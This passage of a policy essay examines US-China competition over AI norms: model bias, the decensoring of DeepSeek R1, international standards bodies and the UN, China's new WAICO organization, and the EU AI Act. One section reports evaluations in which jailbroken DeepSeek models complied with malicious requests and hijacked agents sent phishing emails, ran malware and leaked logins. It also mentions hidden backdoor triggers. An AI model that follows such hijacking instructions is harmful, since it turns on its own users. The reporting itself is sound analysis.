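American models can also influence Chinese ones. DeepSeek said that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Chinese laboratories that deliberately distill Claude or GPT may copy some American assumptions along with coding skills, unless their own post-training removes those assumptions.

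### American assumptions

American models aren't a neutral standard for measuring Chinese bias. Buyl and colleagues found that Western models were particularly positive about people associated with equality, minority groups, multiculturalism and human rights. Many Americans would call these values universal, but a government that disagrees could describe an American model in much the same terms that Knight uses for a Chinese one. The American models also differed clearly from one another on progressive values, so the opinions a buyer gets depend partly on which American model it chooses.

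Some models from outside China also refuse to discuss politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that two Russian models very often refused to discuss political figures in Russian, and that Google's Gemini app had a high refusal rate across languages because of its safety filters. The tests also counted it as a refusal when a model did not recognize the person, so some refusals were not attempts to avoid politics.

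The US government has also begun to set political conditions on AI models. In July 2025, on the same day that he created the program to export American AI, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that should not distort their answers. The order is much narrower than the Chinese rules because it covers only federal purchases, and companies can still sell any model to everyone else.

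But a company may find it cheaper to sell one version of a model than two, so the order could affect what foreign customers get. The order also makes it harder for American diplomats to say that only China's models are under political control. Buyl and colleagues had warned in 2024 about rules meant to make models "unbiased," because people disagree about what neutrality is and a government could impose its own view in the name of neutrality.

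### Taking the censorship out

If foreign developers could easily remove official Chinese narratives from Chinese models, downloads of those models would have much less effect on which countries' ideas about AI the rest of the world adopts. Perplexity, an American search company, made the best-known attempt to remove them. According to *R1dacted* (2025), the company identified about 300 topics that DeepSeek-R1 censored, prepared 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and used these to retrain the model. Perplexity released the result as R1-1776. The company's tests indicated that the censorship was gone and that the model reasoned as well as before.

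In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller version of R1-1776 and found that the success was incomplete. The full-precision model discussed the sensitive topics, but it refused ten groups of them when they stored its parameters as less precise numbers, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own paid service had been running the compressed version. Perplexity had missed the problem because it tested a different version from the one it sold. It fixed the problem by April 2025. A small ministry or university is more likely than Perplexity to need a compressed model and less likely to retest it after compression.

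In the case of R1-1776, a moderate amount of retraining removed most of the refusals, so Knight goes somewhat too far in citing it as evidence that party influence is hard to remove. *Six misconceptions about large language models* adds that other groups have edited or deleted the parameters most closely associated with censorship and report similar success. Telling a model to be fair does much less. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models conflicting national accounts of historical events and found that instructions to be fair had little effect on which account the models favored.

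Refusals are also the easiest form of censorship to find. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. Over 21,708 trials, it counted refusals separately from answers that advanced the Chinese government's account, for example by calling detention facilities in Xinjiang vocational training centers. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while answers advancing the government's account rose. The generations also differ in size and design, so a change in Alibaba's political training may not be the only reason. But a developer who checked only for refusals would wrongly conclude that the newest Qwen was the least censored.

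Bladon and Bent's results suggest that teams with enough skill could use a cheaper method, starting from a base model and doing the post-training themselves. On their test, Qwen's base model showed no significant preference for or against China. A national program like Singapore's, which adapts Qwen, could then decide for itself how the assistant should discuss politics. Most developers have no reason to do this. A company that wants a model to sort invoices, for example, won't ask it about political topics such as Xinjiang, so it will download the finished version.

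### From answers to beliefs

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A government that wanted to use chatbots for propaganda could learn from these results.

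Persuasion experiments provide much less evidence about what happens when a Kenyan accountant uses a Chinese model at work. In an experiment, the system is instructed to change someone's mind about a particular subject, and researchers measure whether it succeeds. The accountant mostly asks about spreadsheets, and the model has no instruction to persuade her of anything. Political content rarely comes up, and she also has newspapers, friends and existing opinions.

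She might see little of it. Suppose she asks 2,000 questions a year and 1 percent of them, or 20, concern Chinese politics. If we treat Kimi's 7 percent score in English as the chance that an answer follows the party line, she would get one or two such answers a year. In Chinese, where Kimi scored 26 percent, she would get about five. These figures are probably too high, because CAISI chose its questions to bring out official narratives.

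Slow influence could still be stronger than a single conversation in some ways. It can continue for years without anyone presenting the other side or warning the user that an answer is slanted. Waight and colleagues showed that slanted answers can reach ordinary people. They reran questions that Chinese-speaking users had asked ChatGPT about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and again found answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. But they did not measure whether these users changed their minds, and relied on other researchers' work for the claim that models persuade. A convincing test would give people in several countries either a Chinese or an American model for some months, then compare how their opinions changed with how opinions changed among people who had neither.

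The usual objection to the idea that models spread values is that customers choose a model for its price and quality. In April 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A business that switches to a Chinese model to save money is not endorsing the Communist Party, any more than someone who buys a Chinese phone is. The business may never see the model's political content, and users who know that a model is Chinese may distrust its answers about Taiwan.

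Against this, Yang and colleagues argue that people are most vulnerable when they don't notice a choice. A user who gets a refusal can look elsewhere, but one who reads a fluent description has no warning that it leaves out a massacre. The same applies when a model drafts a school lesson or summarizes the news for a website, because the reader may not know that anyone used AI or who made the model.

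This is a good reason to worry about education and news, but a weaker one for the many commercial uses in which political questions never come up. People who use Chinese models in Chinese will be the most exposed. They include large communities in Southeast Asia, but not most people in the developing countries whose opinions worry American analysts.

Someone could also come to believe Beijing's account of Taiwan, or think better of the Chinese government, and still reject its ideas about AI, for example by opposing facial recognition on her own street. None of these experiments measured opinions on surveillance, autonomous weapons or safety testing, which are the norms at issue in the argument about American influence.

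### If beliefs barely change

Even if using a model had almost no effect on political beliefs, part of the argument would survive, because developers who build on someone else's model also inherit technical choices, which are closer to AI norms than opinions about Taiwan are. One of these is how well the model resists misuse. When CAISI tested models in 2025 using a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get around safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

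Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. These results cover one company's models from 2025, and newer Chinese models may do better.

Technical defaults can spread even among people who dislike China. If thousands of foreign products are built on models with weak safeguards, customers may come to accept weak safeguards as normal. The companies that sell those products would then have a reason to oppose stricter technical standards, because they would have to rebuild what they had already sold to meet them.

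Where users' data goes is another default, but it depends on how people use the model. Knight points out that questions typed into DeepSeek's own app go to China, where the law gives the government access to data it considers relevant to national security. A hospital that runs the downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to send anything to DeepSeek. Knight also warns that a developer could hide instructions in a model that make it misbehave when someone types a certain phrase. Downloading the model would not remove that danger, although she describes the technique as still emerging.

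This narrower argument doesn't support speed in general. An American company that cut its safety testing to reach foreign customers sooner might itself spread weak safeguards. Pacing would leave existing American models on the market with their protections in place. Keeping the best-protected models closed does more harm, because projects like Singapore's will then build on less secure ones. A criminal can strip the safeguards from an open model, but an honest developer has good reason to keep the protection against hijacking, because it defends the developer's own customers.

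## Who writes the international rules

If weak safeguards can spread with cheap models, an agreed rule on safeguards could stop the spread. Governments and companies write AI rules in technical standards bodies, at the United Nations, at summits, and in organizations that countries choose to join. Most of these texts are not binding, but they still matter because a ministry that needs a rule will often copy an existing one.

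### Technical standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Each country sends one delegation, and engineers from companies and universities fill most of the seats. A delegation that wants a new standard submits a proposal. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must accept it, and in a large committee at least five must promise to provide experts. The experts then draft the text, often over several years, before the countries vote on it.

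Every country has one vote, so a large country gains its extra influence before the vote. Whoever writes the first draft chooses the definitions that everyone else amends. The editor chooses the wording of compromises, and the secretariat, which for AI is the American National Standards Institute, manages the timetable. These roles cost money because someone has to pay engineers to attend meetings.

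Governments have more control at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Companies can join and submit drafts, but member states make the final decisions. Developing countries with few standards engineers often adopt ITU standards as national policy, which is why Chinese companies' proposals for facial recognition standards caused alarm in 2019. Who leads the ITU also matters. A Chinese official led it from 2015 to 2022, and an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, then beat a Russian candidate to succeed him.

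International standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on them where suitable ones exist. A standard for testing whether an AI agent resists hijacking could therefore do more to address the weaknesses CAISI found in DeepSeek's models than a declaration by presidents.

People who think China is winning in these bodies usually cite the number of proposals it submits, but that number measures effort rather than influence. A proposal can fail or become a standard that nobody uses, and a Chinese draft may succeed simply because it is good engineering. In *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) worried about China's growing participation, but also that an overreaction by Washington could undermine the system.

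Washington's hostility to global governance probably damages US influence less in standard-setting than elsewhere. Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) describes standard-setting as led by the private sector, and engineers from American companies can keep attending standards meetings whatever their government thinks of the UN. The administration also wants to lead in this area, according to CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, which recommends that it start with shared tests for AI systems used in national security.

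### The United Nations

Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote, and the Assembly's resolutions on AI do not bind them. A country gains influence by drafting a resolution, because the drafter decides which amendments to accept. It also gains influence by getting other countries to put their names to the text as co-sponsors. Co-sponsoring requires almost nothing of a government, so a long list of co-sponsors mostly means that few governments objected to the text.

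*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) found in both countries' policy statements that American and Chinese officials disagree about how large a role the UN should have in AI governance and which values the rules should reflect. China has a reason to favor the UN, because developing countries hold most of the votes there.

### Summits and clubs

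The host of a summit chooses the theme, sends the invitations and usually writes the first draft of the declaration. Guests gain influence by sending senior people, offering money, or threatening not to sign. The hosts' priorities have changed. Britain called its 2023 meeting an AI Safety Summit, France called its own an AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit. France chose its title before Trump returned to office, so the move away from safety was not only an American decision.

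The founders of an organization that countries choose to join have the most influence, because they write the charter that later members accept. The Global Partnership on AI has 46 member countries and the European Union, and works within the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists the United States as a member of the partnership, but not China. New members need the consent of all existing ones, so the United States can keep a country out.

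### Two periods of American policy

The Biden administration promoted AI safety abroad in 2023 and 2024. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has opposed global governance of AI, though it has not refused every international text on AI.

| Date | Event | Outcome | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, revised that November | Declaration on responsible military use of AI | Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not China | Wrote it |
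| November 2023 | Bletchley summit, Britain | 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote; more than 120 co-sponsors | Wrote it |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity | Adopted without a vote; more than 140 co-sponsors | Co-sponsored China's text |
| September 2024 | Military AI summit, Seoul | About 60 countries endorsed the final text, but not China | Endorsed |
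| November 2024 | First meeting of the network of AI safety institutes, San Francisco | Nine countries and the EU took part | Hosted |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | About 60 countries signed, including China | Refused |
| August 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | Adopted without a vote | Rejected UN governance of AI a month later |
| February 2026 | Military AI summit, A Coruña, Spain | 35 of 85 countries signed, but not China | Refused |
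| February 2026 | UN vote appointing the panel's 40 experts | 117 to 2 | Voted no, with Paraguay |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | More than 80 countries signed, including China | Signed |

American caution did not isolate the United States in the first period. At Bletchley, the signatories accepted that the most advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. China co-sponsored the American resolution of March 2024, which asked countries not to use AI systems that could not comply with human rights law. American diplomats also promised help with development in the text and put "sustainable development" in its title. The result therefore shows that developing countries would accept safety language from Washington when it came with something they wanted, not that they liked hearing about danger.

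China's resolution four months later was about sharing the benefits of AI, and its call for a non-discriminatory business environment was an indirect criticism of American export controls. It attracted about 20 more co-sponsors than the American one. The difference is small and co-sponsor counts are weak evidence, but the result fits Drexel's claim that Beijing's message was more attractive.

The safety institutes are better evidence of influence than any signature. After the Bletchley summit and the creation of the first institutes in Britain and the United States, a group of Chinese experts with international contacts built a Chinese counterpart, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They designed it to take part in global discussions of frontier risks while fitting into Chinese politics. Carnegie adds that the group may have influenced China's leaders. A rival thus created an institution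 partly in response to American and British actions, though Britain deserves much of the credit because it held the summit.

Washington kept only parts of this work in the second period. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes how the safety institutes and American work on AI standards narrowed to cybersecurity and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It also describes American attacks on countries and international organizations that wanted to coordinate on bias, privacy and misinformation.

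The United States was less isolated than the 117 to 2 vote suggests, because 74 members abstained or did not vote. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government still signed the voluntary declaration. The United States could evidently accept a text about adoption and access that created no authority over American companies.

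Military AI is the only area in the table where both the United States and China stayed out. About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul text with American support, but only 35 signed the A Coruña text without that support. Some of the others may have followed Washington, or they may have disliked the more detailed text. In either case, China did not take over as the leader on this norm. The norm lost support, a possibility people can overlook when they describe a contest between American and Chinese ideas.

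Failing to promote responsible military AI may also hurt the American armed forces. Breaking Defense (2025) published an argument that Washington should promote it out of self-interest, because accidents could escalate a crisis or turn the public against the technology and slow its adoption.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile built its own organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, when he presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai three days after Washington published *Winning the Race*. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* describes the original proposal, under which the organization would match countries that have AI technology with countries that need it, remove barriers to the movement of talent and data, and help developing countries build their own capacity.

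On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and 12 Asian founders. The agreement's stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair," so China's message to developing countries includes safety as well as opportunity.

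UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the next day he called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023, and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. His presence gave the organization some of the UN's legitimacy.

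The fullest analysis of the founding text is *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column for the newspaper Kommersant by a Russian specialist, Sytnik (2026). Each member has one vote on the council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. The organization deals only with civilian AI.

By 12 August there were 38 founding states. If all of them vote, 26 can pass a decision and 13 can block one, so China cannot impose anything by its own vote. Sytnik points instead to how decisions are prepared. The secretariat is in Shanghai, and China's government keeps the treaty documents. The agreement does not create an independent scientific body, limit how much one donor may give, or require the organization to rotate posts among regions or publish its donors. Under such rules, a rich host could gain a lot of influence without winning a contested vote.

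No member of the G7 or the European Union is among Waico's founders. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico shortly before the November summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

Membership in WAICO does not prove that a country has adopted Chinese ideas about AI. Brazil and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that protects supply chains for chips and AI, a month before it signed up to WAICO. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in both WAICO and Pax Silica could lose their place in Pax Silica. If Washington carries out the threat, some governments will have to choose between the two. The threat also suggests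 that American officials take WAICO seriously.

WAICO is also very new. According to a Foreign Ministry briefing reported in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), China's legislature ratified the agreement only in November, and many other founders had not yet finished ratifying it. The ministry's stated priority is practical cooperation in developing countries, but the organization also intends to help coordinate technical standards, so rules may come later.

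WAICO's members already have a platform that the United States has no part in. No American delegate attended the organization's first summit, in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. An Iranian official there also accused the United States and Israel of using AI in a war in which 168 pupils died at one school, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

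### The case for American participation

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) makes the most detailed argument that this will hurt the United States. Wong and Fedasiuk both work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They first argue that Chinese regulators have so far treated AI safety mainly as regime security. For example, an AI safety test from a Chinese government think tank includes a category for "sensitive politics," which covers territorial claims and historical questions.

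Wong and Fedasiuk then explain how such rules could spread. If a government in a poorer country buys cheap Chinese systems, runs them on Huawei equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants, copying Chinese regulations is the convenient choice. Once it has copied them, Chinese products comply from the first day and American ones do not, so its next purchase is more likely to be Chinese too. Influence over rules comes last in the five-step chain, but Wong and Fedasiuk think that rules also bring customers, which adds a loop to the chain.

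An American company in such a market would have three bad options. It could build a separate version of its model for that country, with filtered training data and ongoing legal checks. It could stay out and leave the market to Chinese competitors. Or it could comply and suppress answers that Beijing finds inconvenient. Google faced this choice with its search engine. It entered China in 2006 with censored results, left in 2010, and dropped a plan to return after its employees protested in 2018. Wong and Fedasiuk expect generative AI to be harder, because removing links from a list is easier than predicting everything a model will write.

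The evidence that Chinese AI rules could spread abroad and impose Chinese values on American models is weaker than the reasoning. The examples cited of spreading rules are joint AI standards that China announced with Laos and Cambodia, and efforts to translate Chinese standards for use in Southeast Asia. Neither Laos nor Cambodia is a large market, and the examples don't show a government requiring political censorship of an American model. The best evidence offered of how foreign rules affect American companies comes from the European Union, where Apple delayed several AI features and Meta held back its Llama models. Those cases show that regulation can keep American products out of a market, but the regulation was European and had nothing to do with Chinese values.

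Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's diplomacy may be "more performative than substantive" but argue that it still earns goodwill. They want Washington to take part in multilateral talks, compete for influence in standards bodies, and look for common ground with Japan, Singapore, Britain, Canada and India, each of which is developing its own approach. They think the hardest step is getting Americans to agree on what they want other countries to do with AI. They add that even successful export controls do not determine who writes the rules in markets where China already sells.

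They complain that the administration has treated multilateral bodies as an obstacle to innovation and left them to others. They do not blame safety work for the problem. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, likewise warn that democracies must act or let others define the future of speech. A Lawfare article similarly argues for partnerships with developing countries, on the grounds that Chinese and covert Russian influence may otherwise shape those countries' rules.

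### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The administration began to negotiate with China directly while it opposed global rules. Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

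At their Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November. Before he left for that meeting, Bessent said its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

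Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC). In public, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In the summer Xi had been more specific, asking for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, a close US ally, sounded more like Xi than like Trump on this question, calling the lack of global governance an "enormous risk," according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

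According to Bessent, however, both presidents agreed in the private meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails," explaining that superintelligence "may be too super." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

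The military understanding is also vague. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent referring to "any military decisions" at one point and "major" military operations at another. A drone that chooses a single truck as its target would violate the broader version but might comply with the narrower one. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks.

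The Shenzhen understanding has a precedent. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If the understanding holds, it would extend that idea, which the more cautious Biden administration had put to Beijing, to other weapons. But Xi has also called for human control, so nobody can show that either country persuaded the other.

These talks are a form of influence that UN vote counts don't measure. The two countries that build almost all frontier models could settle a norm between themselves and expect others to follow. The other 191 UN members would have no say, which is the outcome Kumari feared from New Delhi.

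### Did less caution bring more influence?

The United States seems to have lost influence at the UN and in new international organizations after January 2025, when Washington stopped talking about AI's dangers and started talking about its opportunities. It went from writing a resolution that nobody opposed to losing a vote by 117 to 2, while China founded an organization with 38 members. If official caution had been reducing US influence over the rules, that influence should have recovered after the change.

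This counts against the claims that caution was the main cause of lost influence and that dropping it would be enough to win influence back. It is a better test of Drexel's argument about discouraging talk than of the five-step chain, because the Biden administration never slowed American AI much.

Much else changed at the same time, which also weakens the comparison. From 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners and cut most of its foreign aid, and in January 2026 it announced its withdrawal from 66 international organizations. A government that voted against Washington on the AI panel, or signed China's agreement, may have been reacting to any of these. With only two periods to compare, we can't separate the effects.

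Timing is another difficulty. WAICO's first members signed 18 months after the American warnings had stopped, when the United States was offering complete packages of its own technology, so any damage from the warnings would have to have lasted a long time. The record doesn't rule this out. Diplomacy is slow, and China's gains in 2026 grew out of initiatives it launched in 2023 and 2024. Someone who agrees with Drexel could argue that American warnings in those years created the demand for a more hopeful offer, and that Beijing benefited later.

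American absence explains the pattern better, though not completely. The United States did well when it took part and offered something, as with its 2024 resolution, and did badly when it refused. The most useful case is New Delhi, where it took part without promoting safety and signed the same text as more than 80 other countries. A government could get results by taking part whether or not it was cautious, so American influence over the rules may depend less on the tone of US policy than on whether American diplomats attend and bring a proposal.

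The periods are also less distinct than they seem. By the autumn of 2026 the administration had become more cautious about AI at home and in its dealings with Beijing, but remained hostile to multilateral rules. An American government can evidently worry about AI and still refuse to discuss it at the UN.

### The administration's reply

The administration would not accept that it lost anything by refusing to sign. In the AI Action Plan, it complained that many international bodies had promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A country gains nothing by signing a text without substance, and it helps its rivals by signing one that works against its interests. The leading AI power can also have more influence by staying out, if its absence makes a declaration on AI look unimportant.

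This argument has some merit. China signed at Bletchley and in Paris, but no Chinese model is known to be safer because of the Paris declaration. The voluntary Delhi text may have been so mild because India wanted an American signature. The administration has also been building its own coalition. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a Pax Silica declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Those ten countries matter far more to AI production than most of WAICO's founders do.

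The reply works best for declarations. It works less well for bodies that continue despite a US refusal, such as the UN's scientific panel, which will publish its reports whether or not the United States approved its members. It is weakest for technical standards and national laws. An American company that sells in Jakarta must follow Indonesian rules even if the US government refused to discuss them. Pax Silica covers who may supply chips and who must protect them, but it has much less on how a police force or hospital should use AI, so it is not a substitute for taking part in the bodies that deal with those questions.

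Refusing a bad text can lead to a better one, but only if other countries believe Washington would sign it. The Biden administration gave them such a text in March 2024. The Trump administration has said clearly what it opposes but has yet to say what the guardrails it wants with China would require.

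## How caution can win influence

Some supporters of caution claim that it would give the United States more influence over AI norms. Other countries might copy a careful country's rules, trust its products more, or imitate it because AI does less damage there. Any of these effects could make up for some of the influence the United States would lose by having a smaller lead.

### Rules that others copy

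The European Union is the usual example of influence through regulation. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect," and *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) describes two forms of it. In the de facto form, companies that must follow EU rules in Europe follow them everywhere, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. In the de jure form, other governments pass similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply lobby for them. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* illustrates both with privacy law. Many websites around the world began asking users for consent, as the EU requires, and other countries then passed laws that resembled Europe's.

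Bradford argues that a government can have this effect only if it meets five conditions. American rules on frontier AI would meet some of them easily.

To spread its rules abroad, a country needs a market so large that companies can't afford to stay out of it. The United States has one. It also has most of the frontier developers, so Washington can regulate them directly, and the effects reach other countries through their products. It would have less leverage over a Chinese laboratory that gives its models away and earns little from American customers.

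To regulate, a government needs institutions with the skill and legal power to enforce its rules. CAISI has the skill to test frontier models, but the US government's review of new models before release is voluntary.

A country needs strict rules to gain this kind of influence. When two equally powerful regulators disagree, Bradford expects the stricter one to prevail, because companies that want a single product build it to the stricter rules. She thinks the United States has lacked this influence mainly because it has been unwilling to regulate since the early 1990s. It has no general federal law on frontier AI, so it does not meet this condition.

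Rules are harder to escape when they target consumers, who stay where they are, rather than capital, which can leave. A company could hardly escape a rule on models sold to Americans, but it could more easily escape a rule on training runs inside the United States by training in another country.

A country's rules can spread abroad when they cover products that aren't worth making in two versions. Training a frontier model costs so much that companies have little reason to train a separate one for each country, so a rule on how they train or test a model would reach foreign users too. Companies can more easily vary labels, filters and release dates by country. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services.

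By these criteria, the American rule most likely to spread would require safety tests before anyone could sell a frontier model in the United States. A company would test the model once, and every foreign customer would get the tested version.

### What the AI Act has changed abroad

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas like hiring and credit. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The law binds any company in the world whose AI reaches users in the EU (Nagrath 2026, *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*).

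Few governments had copied the EU's AI Act by about 2025, according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*. Peru had passed two similar laws, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Brazil's Senate approved a bill with similar risk levels in late 2024, after industry weakened some provisions. Canada's comparable bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but the country belongs to the EU's single market. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland chose lighter approaches.

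South Korea's AI law borrows the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency but leaves out its heavy pre-launch checks. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000, while the EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide revenue. Someone counting laws that mention risk would attribute South Korea's to European influence, even though companies would find little resemblance between the two.

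CEPA gives several reasons for the weak response. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one text that even European lawyers find hard to follow. It makes companies pay for audits and paperwork before they have sold anything. Many governments expect AI to bring more benefit than harm, whereas almost all already agreed that privacy needed protection. CEPA adds that one widely reported AI failure could change their minds, and they would then have the Act to copy.

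Companies have reacted to the EU AI Act more than governments have. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Only 13 percent have any formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those, or about 205 companies, cite the Act in their public disclosures. Of the companies that cite it, 47 percent have their headquarters outside the EU. That is about 96 companies, or 3 percent of the sample, and about 34 of them are American.

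The article says these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but it also points out that the Act covers foreign companies whose AI is used in the EU. Many of the 96 probably cite the Act because they must obey it in Europe. A citation doesn't show that a company treats a customer in Kenya the way it treats one in France.

The better evidence of a de facto effect is that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with parts of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The study attributes this to their wish to keep selling in Europe. Since these companies mostly sell the same models everywhere, any extra testing they do for the EU also protects customers elsewhere.

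Countries sometimes copy foreign rules without admiring them. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that the EU spreads its rules partly by making them a condition of access to its market, so people in other countries live under rules they had no part in writing. ITIF is a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund, and it opposes much European regulation. But governments in developing countries have made the same complaint about powerful countries for decades, and American rules could provoke it too.

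### Why the EU postponed its own rules

In July 2026 the EU delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August. They will now apply from December 2027 to systems used on their own, such as hiring software, and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It gives practical reasons for the changes: compliance was more burdensome than expected because the national authorities and the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready on time.

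Politics mattered too. The Council of the EU's statement on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, presents the law as a step toward a more competitive Europe and refers to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that American and European technology firms had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had also raised concerns. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, denied that the EU was backing down.

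Critics say the delay widens a gap in the Act, which is not retroactive. A hiring system put on the market before December 2027 may never have to comply unless its design changes significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes a member of the European Parliament who expects this to encourage companies to sell their riskiest systems early. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by contrast, thinks the Act overregulates and that the Omnibus only bought time.

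The Digital Omnibus did not delay the rules that matter most for frontier AI. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Omnibus also added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

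Still, the delay makes the Act poor evidence for or against Bradford's theory for now. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's rules would be especially likely to change the global practice of large American companies that sell high-risk systems. Those rules do not yet apply. The delay may also discourage imitators, since a government that had copied the original timetable would now be stricter than the EU. An American government that wanted others to copy its rules could avoid this problem by agreeing on the tests before it set a deadline.

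### American state laws

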